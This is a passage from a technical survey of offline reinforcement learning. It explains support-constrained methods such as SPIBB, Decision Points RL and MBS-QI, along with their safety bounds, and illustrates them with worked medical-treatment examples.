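| B lacks support, and Q(A) is −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |

Keeping the probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.92, so a tenth of B's doubtful estimate still enters the target. The policy would actually earn 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62 in this state, so the estimate is 0.3 too high. Unconstrained FQI would estimate 2 and earn −1, an error of 3, which is ten times as large.

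Even a small weight on an unsupported action adds up if it recurs at every step. Suppose that in every state the policy takes an unsupported action with probability q, and that the estimated value of this action is too high by δ. The error in the values of the supported actions then settles at γqδ/(1 − γ(1 − q)). With q = 0.1, this is 0.47δ for γ = 0.9 and 0.91δ for γ = 0.99, because a policy that takes an unsupported action one time in ten will almost certainly take one within a hundred steps. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues use γ = 0.99 but stop after ten rounds, when the error in this example would have reached 0.62δ.

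The last row shows the problem with negative values mentioned earlier. Zero is higher than A's estimate of −0.5, so the lowest-value rule gives the state a value that no supported action can achieve. Using a true lower bound avoids this. If no reward is below −1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10.

Another remedy is to add a constant to every reward so that none is negative, but this can change which policy is best when episodes differ in length. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a treatment that ends after one step with a reward of −0.5 is better than one that gives −0.5 at each of two steps, because the longer treatment's return is −0.95. If we add 1 to each reward, the returns become 0.5 and 0.95, and the longer treatment has the higher return.

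### States where no action has support

With complete trajectories and a count threshold of one, every recorded next state has at least one permitted action, the one taken there. A higher threshold can leave a state with no permitted actions. If a program excludes actions by setting their values to minus infinity, the target computed from that state is also minus infinity, and the regression fails.

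The easiest fix is to drop transitions into states where no action has enough support, but this can make a dangerous action look good. Suppose a drug helps seven patients in ten and sends the other three into such states. If the program drops those three transitions, it estimates the drug's value from the seven successes alone. The lowest-value rule keeps the three transitions and assigns the lowest possible value to the states they lead to. The learned policy then avoids actions that lead to unfamiliar states, including some that are harmless.

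The finished policy has the same problem when a new patient is unlike anyone in the records. The lowest-value rule gives every action the same value in such a state, so a program that doesn't check for this case returns whichever action comes first in its list.

### Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping

Laroche and colleagues designed their method, SPIBB, for cases where a working policy already exists and its owners want to improve it without risking worse performance. They call the existing policy the *baseline* and assume that it collected the data and that the program can look up its action probabilities. This is realistic for a hand-written dialogue system, for example, because its rules are available.

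In each state, SPIBB keeps the baseline policy's probability for every unsupported action and assigns the remaining probability to the supported action with the highest Q-value. If only one action has support, the policy doesn't change, so SPIBB can improve on the baseline only in states with at least two.

The researchers also tested a relaxed version, in which an unsupported action may lose probability but not gain any. Their example has four actions:

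| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Supported? | SPIBB | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average estimated value is 2.6 for the baseline, 3.0 for SPIBB and 3.2 for the relaxed version. Some of the gain from 3.0 to 3.2 may not be real. The relaxed version drops action 1, whose estimate is low, and keeps action 4, whose estimate is high, although neither estimate is reliable. It therefore discards underestimated actions and keeps overestimated ones, which brings back part of the bias the constraint is meant to remove.

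Only the strict version has a safety proof, but the relaxed version was usually safer in experiments. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) also describes the relaxed version as empirically better. Laroche and colleagues' explanation is that a decent baseline mostly takes good actions, so an action it rarely takes is often bad, and dropping it helps. When they collected the data with a uniformly random policy instead, the strict version did slightly better.

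### What SPIBB guarantees

With probability at least 1 − p, the strict version's true return falls short of the baseline's by no more than

4V_max/(1−γ) · √((2/k) · ln(2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / p)) − G

Here V_max is the largest possible size of a return, k is the count threshold, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. G is the method's estimate, from the batch, of the improvement over the baseline. The guarantee requires a finite number of states and actions, a known baseline, and data that this baseline collected.

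A guarantee is possible even though unreliable estimates still enter the targets. The proof relies on the learned policy taking each unsupported action exactly as often as the baseline did. Suppose a supported action leads to a state where the baseline sometimes takes a rare action. At least k recorded trajectories contain the supported action and what the baseline did afterwards, with rare actions appearing about as often as the baseline takes them. The estimate for a rare action may be far off, but it has little weight, and the average over everything that followed is reliable.

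This argument works only if the estimate for the rare action comes from what happened after that action in that state. The proof doesn't cover estimates extrapolated from other states, such as B's estimate at 0.80 in the six-transition batch. Its formulas don't define a value for a state and action with no records.

The bound is also too loose to be useful at realistic thresholds. One of the test problems is a 5 by 5 grid with four actions, γ = 0.95 and a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so V_max is 1. With k = 20 and p = 0.05, the first term of the bound is about 128, but a policy can lose at most the baseline's return of 0.4. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million examples of each supported action. The paper on soft baseline bootstrapping uses a threshold of 10 because it seemed the best compromise in experiments.

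The evidence that SPIBB is safe in practice therefore comes from simulations. Laroche and colleagues drew 100,000 batches from the grid and examined the worst 1 per cent of the resulting policies. Ordinary batch learning improved on the baseline on average, but its worst policies were far worse than the baseline, even with some very large batches. This happened because the baseline took certain actions so rarely that the batch contained only one or two examples of them, and the learner relied on those examples. SPIBB's worst policies performed at least as well as the baseline, apart from slight shortfalls when the threshold was low and the batch had only ten trajectories.

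SPIBB's caution is a disadvantage when the baseline is poor. On randomly generated problems with a near-random baseline, ordinary learning did better than SPIBB on small batches. With a very good baseline, only the two SPIBB versions avoided serious losses in the worst runs.

To use SPIBB with continuous states, Laroche and colleagues replaced exact counts with a graded version of the similarity radius. A recorded example of the same action at distance d counts as max(0, 1 − d), so one at distance 0.2 counts as 0.8 of an example. They used this count with a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter with nine possible thrusts. Without SPIBB, the same network did much worse than the baseline. With SPIBB, it beat the baseline on average at every count threshold of 1 or more. It also beat the baseline in the worst tenth of runs at thresholds of 8 or more.

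### Estimating the behaviour policy

With hospital records, a program has to estimate the baseline's probabilities. The estimate is least accurate where records are few, which is where SPIBB relies on it most. If the records contain only two similar patients, and they received different treatments, the estimated probability of each treatment is 50 per cent, whatever the doctors' real habits.

A wrong estimate of how often doctors give each treatment can make the policy worse than the doctors, even if it only tries to copy them. Suppose that in state 0.80 doctors give the harmful treatment B 2 per cent of the time, but the program estimates 10 per cent. The doctors average 0.98 × 0.8 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.764, while a policy that copies the estimated probabilities averages 0.62.

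Copying can do harm even if the probabilities are exact. Doctors may give B to one patient in ten because that patient is allergic to A, while the recorded state may not mention allergies. Drawing the treatment at random with the same probabilities would then give A to most of the allergic patients. SPIBB's guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that the baseline's choices depend only on the recorded state.

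Sharma and colleagues tested SPIBB on a simulated grid with the true behaviour policy and with an estimated one. The estimated policy made the worst runs considerably worse.

Support-constrained FQI, the method of Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues, works entirely with estimated probabilities, separately for each machine setting and its three actions (up, down or unchanged). If cluster c contains N(c) recorded hours, of which N(c, a) have action a, the method estimates

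b̂(a) = (N(c, a) + 0.001) / (N(c) + 0.003)

An action with fewer than k examples in the cluster lacks support and keeps its probability under b̂. The remaining probability goes to the supported action with the highest Q-value. If no action has support, the policy follows b̂ for all three.

The added 0.001 gives an untried action almost no weight. The data cover 78 patients for an average of 80 hours each, and two-thirds of the patients are used for training, so each of the 100 clusters holds about 42 hours on average. In a cluster of that size, an untried action gets a probability of about 1 in 42,000, and its extrapolated value hardly affects the target. Most of the weight on unsupported actions goes to those with a few examples. With k = 5, an action with four examples keeps a probability of nearly 10 per cent, and with k = 15, an action with 14 examples keeps 33 per cent. Raising the threshold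 therefore gives unsupported estimates more weight in the target, though the estimates it adds rest on more data.

A threshold of 15 is high here, since an action must account for more than a third of the hours in an average cluster to meet it. Clinicians usually leave the settings unchanged, so leaving them unchanged will often be the only supported action, and the policy then just reproduces the estimated behaviour.

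SPIBB's guarantee doesn't carry over to this method because the states are continuous, the behaviour policy is an estimate, and the regression can use examples from outside the cluster.

### Decision Points RL

Decision Points RL, a method by Sharma and colleagues, recommends an action only where the records give good evidence for it, and otherwise returns "defer". It avoids estimating the behaviour policy during training. An earlier form of the idea appears in Zhang's Harvard bachelor's thesis (2020), *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Batch Reinforcement Learning*.

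An action a in state s has to pass two tests:

n(s, a) ≥ k and Q̂_b(s, a) ≥ V̂_b(s)

The first test is the usual count threshold. The second, an *advantage test*, compares Q̂_b(s, a), the average return in the recorded trajectories after someone took a in s, with V̂_b(s), the average return in all recorded trajectories from s onwards. A state where at least one action passes both tests is a *decision point*.

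For example, suppose 40 similar patients received one of three treatments:

| Treatment | Patients | Average return | Passes with k = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0.6 | No, below the overall average |
| B | 12 | 1.0 | Yes |
| C | 3 | 2.0 | No, too few examples |

The overall average is 0.825, so the method recommends B. With k = 20, only A has enough examples, but A fails the advantage test, so the method defers. A permitted set based on counts alone would have contained A.

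The advantage test does not check statistical significance, so a treatment that is worse than average can pass by chance. For example, if returns have a standard deviation of 1 and the overall average is known precisely, a treatment whose true average is 0.1 lower passes about one time in three with 20 examples, and one time in six with 100.

When the number of states is finite, the method plans several decisions ahead in a reduced problem that contains only the decision points. A single step in this problem runs from one decision point to the next one in the same trajectory, however many recorded steps lie between them. The value of an action is

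Q(s, a) = R̃(s, a) + Σ P̃(s′|s, a) · γ̃(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over the decision points s′ that could come next. R̃ is the average discounted reward collected on the way, P̃ is the share of recorded journeys that reach s′ next, and γ̃ is the average discount for the length of the journey.

Suppose two trajectories lead from s to the same s′ after action a, and γ = 0.9. One takes two steps, with rewards 1 and 0, and the other takes four, with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 0. Their total discounted rewards average (1 + 0.81)/2 = 0.905, and their discounts on V(s′) average (0.81 + 0.656)/2 = 0.733. If V(s′) is 2, the action is worth 0.905 + 0.733 × 2 = 2.37.

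The states between decision points affect the result only through what actually happened there. Sharma and colleagues emphasise that this lets the method use data from rarely visited states without estimating a value for each of them. The published formulas count only trajectory segments that reach another decision point. An implementation therefore also has to treat the end of a trajectory as a decision point, or it loses all the rewards after the last ordinary decision point.

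For continuous states, the method uses the one-step rule described earlier, which applies the two tests to the records within the similarity radius. It also defers whenever there are k or fewer similar records across all actions.

### The bound and its price

For a finite number of states, Sharma and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − p, the return falls short of the behaviour policy's by no more than

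V_max/(1−γ) · √(ln(C/p)/k)

where C is the number of state-action pairs with at least k examples. The total number of states and actions doesn't appear, so adding states that people rarely visit doesn't loosen the bound.

The proof has three steps. Each recommended action has an estimated advantage of at least zero and at least k examples, so with high probability its true advantage is not far below zero. In all other states, the new policy follows the behaviour policy, so the advantage there is exactly zero. By a standard result, the difference in return between the two policies is the average advantage along the new policy's path, divided by 1 − γ. The argument holds for any choice among the actions that pass the tests, so the guarantee still holds when the choice is made by planning in the reduced problem.

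The last line of the proof has 2k, but the steps before it support only k. The bound for continuous states, given earlier, also has 2k and builds on the same proof, so its first term is probably too small by a factor of about 1.4. Its other term is 3ε because the proof replaces a state with a similar one three times, and each replacement adds at most ε.

On the 5 by 5 grid with k = 20 and p = 0.05, the bound is about 12, compared with 128 for SPIBB before subtracting G. The bound of 12 is still uninformative, because returns in this problem never exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 300,000 examples of each recommended action.

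The advantage test also rules out some good plans, because an action's recorded return depends on the decisions people made afterwards. In the earlier example of two patients who pass through the same state M, constrained FQI with a count threshold of one combines action a with action y and earns 14. Decision Points RL rejects a because its recorded return of 5 is below the average of 7, but that return was low only because the patient who received action a was given the wrong treatment afterwards. The Decision Points RL policy therefore takes b and then y, and earns 9.

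### Tests on a grid and on Atari games

The main test with a finite number of states uses a 10 by 10 grid with four moves. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and is otherwise random. The data come from a simulated expert that acts perfectly except in a few states, where it chooses the worst move 90 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues drew 500 batches to measure reliability, with between 10 and 500 trajectories per batch. They tried thresholds from 1 to 30 and found that 20 worked well for all the methods that use one.

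Decision Points RL did better than its competitors in the worst 5 per cent of runs and about as well on average. In those worst runs it also did better than SPIBB with an estimated behaviour policy. Higher thresholds made the worst runs safer but lowered the average. The permitted actions then included the best one less often, but the method chose better among them.

The grid suits the method because the expert's mistakes are systematic and confined to a few states. In another test the same researchers designed, one of the ten actions is best, one is mediocre and by far the most common, and the other eight are disastrous but hard to recognise as such. Neither SPIBB nor CQL, the density-constrained method mentioned earlier, reliably learned a safe policy there.

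The Atari test covers five games: Amidar, Bowling, Freeway, Pong and Q*bert. Each method learned from 100,000 recorded moves per game, and the researchers scored it over 20 episodes. Decision Points RL learned good policies in all five games, and a threshold of five examples worked best in each. A separate network first compressed the game states into 16 numbers, so distances between states depended on this representation.

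The comparison favours Decision Points RL in two ways. SPIBB had to use a behaviour policy estimated by a random forest, whereas when Decision Points RL defers in a simulator, the actual recorded player presumably chooses the move. CQL used a very small network, with a single hidden layer of 16 units. The difficulty of the task is unclear because the article gives two different descriptions of the recorded player. The main text describes an expert who takes the worst action half the time. The appendix describes an equal mixture of a fully trained player and one with a tenth of the training, whose moves would often be reasonable.

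### The people who receive the decision

With a threshold of 50, Decision Points RL deferred more than 95 per cent of the time on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. These patients had about 58 recorded decisions each, so the method would make fewer than three recommendations per patient on average. Sharma and colleagues argue that doctors could review so few recommendations quickly, which seems plausible, but they didn't test this with doctors.

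Deferral works only if someone qualified is available for each of the other 55 decisions and knows they have to make it. A doctor who thinks no recommendation means no change is needed will leave patients untreated in the states where the program has the least data. The method gives an explicit "defer" message, which makes this misunderstanding less likely.

The guarantee further assumes that the person who receives the decision acts as the people in the records did. Suppose the program defers in state 0.80, where A is worth 0.8 and B is worth −1. An earlier action leads there with no immediate reward, and its alternative is worth 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the value of that earlier action depends on who is on duty:

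| Who decides in state 0.80 | Average return there | Value of the earlier action |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded doctors, who choose A 90 per cent of the time | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| A doctor who always chooses A | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| A doctor who chooses A half the time | −0.10 | −0.09 |

The earlier action is better than its alternative only if the second doctor is on duty. The value of a deferring policy therefore depends on the doctors it defers to, and a hospital that adopts a policy trained elsewhere may get different results from the same recommendations. Better doctors don't solve the problem entirely, because an action that is better than the recorded average can still be worse than what an experienced specialist would have chosen.

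Another way to decide when to defer, besides a count threshold, is to compare several policies. *Policy Learning with Abstention* first finds a set of policies that look nearly optimal on the data, then uses their disagreements to decide where to abstain. If the probabilities behind the recorded treatments are known, the learned policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. Disagreement is useful only if the policies differ where data are missing, and policies fitted to the same batch can instead agree on an action that nobody tried.

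Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating their method requires access to the behaviour policy, though training does not. One option they suggest is a silent trial, in which the program records its recommendations while doctors decide as usual. This would show how often the program defers and what doctors do in those cases, but not how the same doctors would decide after months of receiving recommendations for some patients and not others.

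## Rarely visited states

A rule that permits actions based only on how often people chose them in a given state can permit an action with almost no data behind it. If a state occurs once in the batch, the one action recorded there has an estimated probability of 100 per cent, so it passes any threshold and the algorithm treats its outcome as reliable. Suppose the action is the gamble from an earlier example, which pays 5 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. If it paid that one time, the state gets a value of 5 instead of 0.5, and the error spreads to every target computed from that state.

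The amount of data behind an action depends on two things, how often the state occurs and how often people choose the action there:

p(s, a) = p(s) · p(a|s)

In a batch of 10,000 transitions, if a state occurs only once, the action taken there has one example, so p(s, a) = 0.0001 and p(a|s) = 1. If another state makes up a tenth of the batch and doctors choose an action there 1 per cent of the time, that action has ten examples, so p(s, a) = 0.001 and p(a|s) = 0.01. A threshold of 5 per cent on p(a|s) therefore permits the first action and excludes the second, even though the second has more examples.

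### Filtering on the state and action together

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues base their method, Marginalized Behavior Supported Q Iteration (MBS-QI), on p(s, a). It takes an estimate p̂(s, a) and a threshold b, and defines a filter:

ζ(s, a) = 1 if p̂(s, a) ≥ b, and 0 otherwise

The filter changes FQI in two places. The target becomes r + γ max ζ(s′, a′) Q(s′, a′), and the final policy takes the action with the highest ζ(s, a) Q(s, a). Unsupported actions therefore get a value of zero, which is the lowest-value rule from the previous section.

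When the number of states is finite, this filter is equivalent to a count threshold. With n transitions, requiring k examples means setting b = k/n, so ten examples out of 10,000 correspond to b = 0.001. With continuous states, p̂ must be an estimated density. In their Atari tests, Sharma and colleagues counted the similar states with the same action and divided by the batch size, which again amounts to a count threshold within a similarity radius.

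The filter can reject every action in a state, which sets the state's value to zero. A relative threshold on p(a|s) prevents this because the most common action in a state always passes.

MBS-PI, from the same paper, is a policy-iteration version. It evaluates a fixed policy π by repeating the regression many times with the target r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) ζ(s′, a′) Q(s′, a′) before improving the policy. In the published version, the two methods are called Pessimistic Q Iteration (PQI) and Pessimistic Policy Iteration (PPI), and later papers mostly use these names.

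### The combination lock

Liu and colleagues use two small problems to show how earlier algorithms fail. One is a *combination lock* with two arms and ten steps. The behaviour policy takes each step along an arm with a fairly high probability, but these probabilities multiply, so very few trajectories reach the end. A rule based on action probabilities permits every step because each is common in its own state. According to Stanford course slides on the example, the batch contains so few visits to the final state that the learner can easily overestimate its reward.

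A made-up medical version shows how often this happens. Patients can have a safe treatment worth 1 or start a course of nine stages. At each stage, doctors continue the course half the time and otherwise stop it, and patients whose course is stopped get a reward of 0. Only one in 512 patients who start the course finishes it and gets the gamble, which is worth 0.5 on average. Rewards are not discounted.

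| Patients who start the course | Average number who finish | Chance of preferring the course, probability rule | Chance of preferring the course, ten examples required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 2% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 8% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 195 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Adding data makes the probability rule perform worse at first. With 100 patients, usually nobody finishes the course, so no lucky success can make the learner overvalue it. With 1,000, a few finish, and one success among them is enough to make the course look better than the safe treatment.

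Requiring ten examples prevents this mistake with 1,000 patients but not with 10,000. With 10,000 patients, the gamble has about 20 examples and passes the filter, but 20 are too few to judge it reliably. The joint filter ensures a minimum amount of data, but whether that minimum is enough depends on how much the outcomes vary.

Tabular batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQL) fails on the lock, even when Liu and colleagues add a minimum action probability. BEAR, a neural-network method whose tabular form is essentially BCQL with such a minimum, also fails.

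### The rare transition

The other problem lasts only two steps. SPIBB gives unsupported actions the same probability as the behaviour policy does, and the problem shows how this can fail when SPIBB has to estimate that probability.

In another made-up example, this leads to a wrong choice. A safe treatment is worth 1. The alternative leads to a state where the usual follow-up is worth 0.5. Doctors in that state choose an unusual follow-up once in 1,000 cases, and it is worth 20 one time in 20 and otherwise nothing. The batch contains 20 patients in this state, one of whom had the unusual follow-up, with a result worth 20. The methods in the table require ten examples for support.

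| Method | Calculation | Value of the alternative | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, estimated probability | 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 20 | 1.48 | alternative |
| SPIBB, true probability | 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 20 | 0.52 | safe treatment |
| MBS-QI | larger of 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | safe treatment |

SPIBB overestimates the alternative because the same patient distorts two estimates. The patient's lucky outcome makes the unusual follow-up look valuable, and because there are only 20 patients, this one case makes the follow-up look 50 times as common as it is. If SPIBB used the true probability, the lucky outcome would hardly affect its estimate of the alternative.

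Liu and colleagues ran each algorithm on their own two problems 100 times for each batch size, with b set to ten examples, and counted how often it found the best policy. On the rare-transition problem, the earlier algorithms did worse as the batch grew and began to include rare events, and they recovered only when the batch was very large. MBS-QI and MBS-PI succeeded on both problems when the data covered the best policy.

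### The error bound

Liu and colleagues prove a bound for MBS-QI that compares the learned policy π̂ with any other policy π. With probability at least 1 − 2p,

v(π) − v(π̂) ≤ 2C/(1−γ)² · [V_max √(208 ln(|F|/p)/(3n)) + 2√ε_F + V_max ε_p + R(π)] + (2γᴺ + ε_ζ) V_max/(1−γ)

where C = U/b. Here v is a policy's expected return, V_max is the largest possible return and N is the number of rounds. The other symbols have these meanings:

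- **U** is the highest probability, or density, that any policy can give to any state and action at any step. In a finite problem it is at most 1.
- **|F|** is the number of Q-functions the regression can choose from, and **ε_F** measures how badly the best of them may fit the filtered targets.
- **ε_p** is the density-estimation error, half the total absolute difference between p̂ and p.
- **ε_ζ** is the discounted share of time that π spends on unsupported actions.
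- **R(π)** is a residual term that the bound for MBS-PI doesn't have.

Lowering b increases C, which multiplies every error in the square brackets, including the density-estimation error. But it also lets more actions pass the filter, which reduces ε_ζ and allows a comparison with better policies.

If b stays fixed, the sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. If the count threshold k stays fixed, b = k/n falls as the batch grows, and the sampling term becomes proportional to √n/k, so it increases with more data. Sharma and colleagues criticise a related bound for MBS-PI for the same problem, saying that adding trajectories in sparse regions can loosen it even if the set of supported actions doesn't change.

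The bound is far too loose to certify a policy in practice. With 10,000 transitions, a threshold of ten examples, γ = 0.9, U = 1, p = 0.05 and only 1,000 candidate Q-functions, the sampling term alone is about 52,000 times V_max, while no policy can lose more than V_max. With b fixed at 0.001, reducing this term to a tenth of V_max would take nearly 3 quadrillion transitions. The bound is useful mainly for seeing what the error depends on.

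The discount factor also has a large effect, because the term 1/(1−γ)² grows from 100 at γ = 0.9 to 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The MBS-PI bound has 1/(1−γ)³ instead, which makes it looser for long horizons.

### The extra term for Q iteration

The residual R(π) is the average size of the change that one exact MBS-QI update makes to the true Q-function of π. It is zero if π already takes the best supported action everywhere. If π is supported but often takes a worse action than it could, the update replaces that action's value with the maximum over supported actions, and the residual is large.

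MBS-PI avoids this term because it evaluates one specific policy at a time. The proof gives every state an imaginary exit action that ends the episode with no further reward. Giving unsupported actions a value of zero is the same as replacing them with this exit. The repeated regressions therefore approach the value of a fixed policy in the altered problem, one that exits wherever the original policy would take an unsupported action.

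Liu and colleagues point out that the estimates in MBS-QI may settle at values that no policy has in the real problem. For example, MBS-QI assigns zero value to a state without supported actions, even if every action available there would earn something. They expect the residual to be small when π is the best well-supported policy, and they found it negligible in their two small problems.

The term R(π) can probably be removed. The proof also covers policies that use the exit. The best policy that takes only supported actions or the exit has a residual of zero, because its Q-function already contains the maximum that the update would compute. In the altered problem, this policy does at least as well as any policy whose unsupported actions have been replaced by the exit. Comparing MBS-QI first with this policy and then with π gives the same bound without R(π).

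### What the data have to cover

Older proofs for FQI assume that the data cover every policy anyone could follow, a condition called *concentrability*. At every step, the probability of a state and action under any policy must be at most C times their probability in the batch. Liu and colleagues describe a case where this assumption is unreasonable. If doctors give a good treatment 99 per cent of the time and a bad one 1 per cent, the data cover the good treatment well. But C must be at least 100, because one possible policy always gives the bad treatment. If patients need ten such decisions in a row and the state records their treatment history, the ratio can reach 100¹⁰. If doctors never give the bad treatment, no finite C satisfies the condition.

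For MBS-QI, it is enough for the data to cover one good policy, even if they cover bad policies poorly. If an optimal policy rarely takes actions with p(s, a) of 2b or less, the learned policy is close to optimal, apart from the other errors in the bound.

The constant C remains, but it now depends on a threshold that the analyst chooses, whereas it used to describe how well the data cover all policies. A NeurIPS reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper asked for a clearer account of what replaces the old assumption, since b and the extra horizon factor seem to play a similar role. Another asked what happens if the supported policies are all poor. In that case, the guarantee only ensures that the result is close to the best of them.

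Only MBS-PI also has a guarantee relative to the behaviour policy, and it holds only in finite problems where the threshold b is no higher than the smallest non-zero p(s, a). If p̂ is accurate, the filter then excludes nothing that people did. A higher threshold may exclude much of the recorded behaviour, and the learned policy can then do worse than the people in the records.

Later theory often replaces the fixed cut-off with a gradual penalty, subtracting from each estimate a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. Lecture slides by Jamieson at the University of Washington compare this approach with treating the recorded frequencies as true. The penalty makes the error depend only on uncertainty about the best policy, rather than on uncertainty about both the best policy and the learned one. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* shows that when nearly all the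 data come from an expert, the error of a penalized method shrinks like 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, so halving it takes twice as much data instead of four times.

### CartPole

Liu and colleagues tested MBS-QI on CartPole, in which a program keeps a pole upright by pushing a simulated cart left or right. They divided the continuous states into 10,000 bins and recorded 10,000 transitions from a nearly optimal player that made a random move with probability ε. They varied ε from 0.1 to 0.9 and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

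The competitors were plain FQI, BCQL with a minimum action probability, SPIBB and imitation. MBS-QI was the only method that performed well at every level of randomness. With most thresholds it only tied with SPIBB, the strongest competitor, but it beat all the others with its best threshold.

The best threshold was higher for data from a less random player, because such a player keeps returning to the same states and produces plenty of examples of many state-action pairs. Random moves spread the same 10,000 transitions over more pairs, so a high threshold removes much of the useful data. The thresholds in the published version correspond to 5, 10 and 50 examples, and at most 200 of the 20,000 pairs can have 50 examples.

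Liu and colleagues first claimed that MBS-QI always did better than imitation and plain FQI. A reviewer objected that imitation seemed to do better at some low values of ε, and the published version says "better than or close to". Reviewers also criticised the unequal tuning, and the published comparison tries more thresholds for SPIBB and BCQL than for MBS-QI. For each method, the researchers reported results for the best threshold, but an analyst who can't try out policies would not know which threshold that was.

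### Hopper

For continuous actions, Liu and colleagues added a state filter to BCQ, which avoids unusual actions by sampling plausible ones from a generative model. They trained a second generative model to recognise unusual states. The resulting method, MBS-QL, assigns a value of about zero to any next state among the 2 per cent that fit the second model worst.

An experiment on the simulated one-legged robot Hopper compared MBS-QL with BCQ, imitation and the standard algorithm DDPG, using 100,000 transitions from a good but noisy controller and five random seeds. BCQ at first improved on imitation and DDPG, but its performance later collapsed, while MBS-QL kept its improvement.

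This result is weaker evidence for the state filter than it seems. MBS-QL also computes its targets directly from the sampled actions, without BCQ's network for adjusting them, so the filter is not the only difference between the two methods. BCQ also scored only about 1,000, compared with about 2,500 in a similar test in its original paper. The researchers attributed the low score to a drop in BCQ's performance after 300,000 training steps, but the reviewer who had noticed the gap was not satisfied.

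In the published version, three D4RL data sets, with the same scoring as before, replace this experiment. A partly trained controller produced the data.

| Robot | Imitation | BCQ | BEAR | BCQ with state filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 36.1 | 40.7 | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 29.0 | 54.5 | 47.6 | 75.2 |
| Walker2d (walking) | 6.6 | 53.1 | 33.2 | 68.1 |

The state filter is associated with a clear gain on two of the three robots. But Liu and colleagues ran only their own method, again with five seeds, and took the other scores from the benchmark's published results. They mention that a better version of BEAR came out after those results.

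A reviewer also questioned whether CartPole and Hopper can test the idea. Both are nearly deterministic, and the data consist of whole trajectories, so a next state is about as common in the batch as the state before it. A joint filter might then do little more than a filter on action probabilities.

Lucky outcomes can't explain much of the gain on Hopper, where outcomes are certain. The BCQL theorem of Fujimoto and colleagues supports this view, since it requires only one observation of an action in such cases. A more likely explanation is that the neural network makes larger errors in regions with little data. The two small problems were not designed to test this, but they remain the better evidence for the original argument about luck.

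### Good actions that lead to many rare states

A joint filter can also reject a good action that people have taken hundreds of times. Sharma and colleagues show this with a problem whose starting state offers three actions. The best action leads to a "forest" of many states, each rare in the data, where outcomes are good. A risky action leads to a similar forest where outcomes are bad. The third action, which the behaviour policy usually takes, leads through frequently visited states to a mediocre outcome.

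The filter rejects the actions in both forests because each state there has so few records. This makes the best action look worthless, so the learned policy takes the middle road. In simulations, MBS-QI did poorly in the worst 5 per cent of runs even with fairly large data sets. Sharma and colleagues point out that a lower threshold may not help, because it can make the policy take the risky action instead.

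This dilemma also appears in a made-up example. Of 2,800 patients, 400 receive the good treatment and 400 the risky one. Each of these two groups is spread evenly over 100 different states, and in each state doctors try each of four follow-ups once. After the good treatment, every follow-up gives a reward of 1. After the risky one, every follow-up gives a reward of 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so its expected reward is 0.4. The other 2,000 patients receive the middle treatment, which has an expected reward of 0.6. There is again no discounting.

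| Estimate | Good treatment | Middle road | Risky treatment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example required | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.38 | risky |
| Two or more examples required | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | middle |
| Average recorded return | 1.0 | 0.6 | about 0.4 | good |

No count threshold leads to the right choice. With a threshold of one, the maximum picks whichever of the four follow-ups did best by chance in each state, which raises the estimate for the risky treatment from 0.4 to 1.38. A higher threshold removes this error but also all the evidence for the good treatment. A threshold on action probabilities doesn't help either, because each follow-up has an estimated probability of 25 per cent and any threshold up to that value permits all four.

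Yet 400 patients are enough to judge each treatment, because the average return after the risky treatment has a standard error of only 0.06. Averaging over all the patients works because it doesn't select the luckiest follow-up in each state. Decision Points RL, the method that defers to people when it lacks good evidence, uses such averages, so it can identify the good treatment.

### Choosing a filter

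A filter that counts records in the next state treats the lock and the forest alike, because the next state is rare in both. They differ in the number of records for the action that leads there. In the medical version of the lock with 1,000 patients, about two take the final step to the gamble, while in the forest 400 patients have the good treatment. An analyst can check for cases like the forest by listing the actions that have ample support but mostly lead to states without any. A value of zero for those actions reflects how their outcomes are spread over the states and is little indication of how good the actions are.

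Using the average recorded return for every rare state works for the lock but fails in the rare-transition example. One lucky patient in the lock adds only 0.005 to the average of the 1,000 who started the course. But in the rare-transition example, one extremely lucky patient raises the average return of the 20 patients to 1.48. With a threshold of ten, Decision Points RL would therefore recommend the alternative, whose true value is about 0.5.

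The better choice therefore depends partly on the rewards. If the reward is survival, coded as 0 or 1, one patient among 20 can change the average by at most 0.05, so recorded averages are fairly safe. Valuing every unfamiliar state at zero would equate it with certain death. If a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest, one of them can dominate the average of a small group, and the zero rule gives better protection. Averages also include the effects of people's later mistakes, which is why Decision Points RL missed the best plan in the earlier example of two patients.

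The description of the state also determines which states are rare. If the 100 states in a forest differ only in ways that don't affect the outcome, a distance that ignores those differences would combine them into one state with 400 patients. Each follow-up would then have 100 examples, and a joint filter with a threshold of ten would find the right treatment. If the differences do affect the outcome, combining the states would hide which follow-up each patient needs.

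## Setting the threshold and estimating the policy's value

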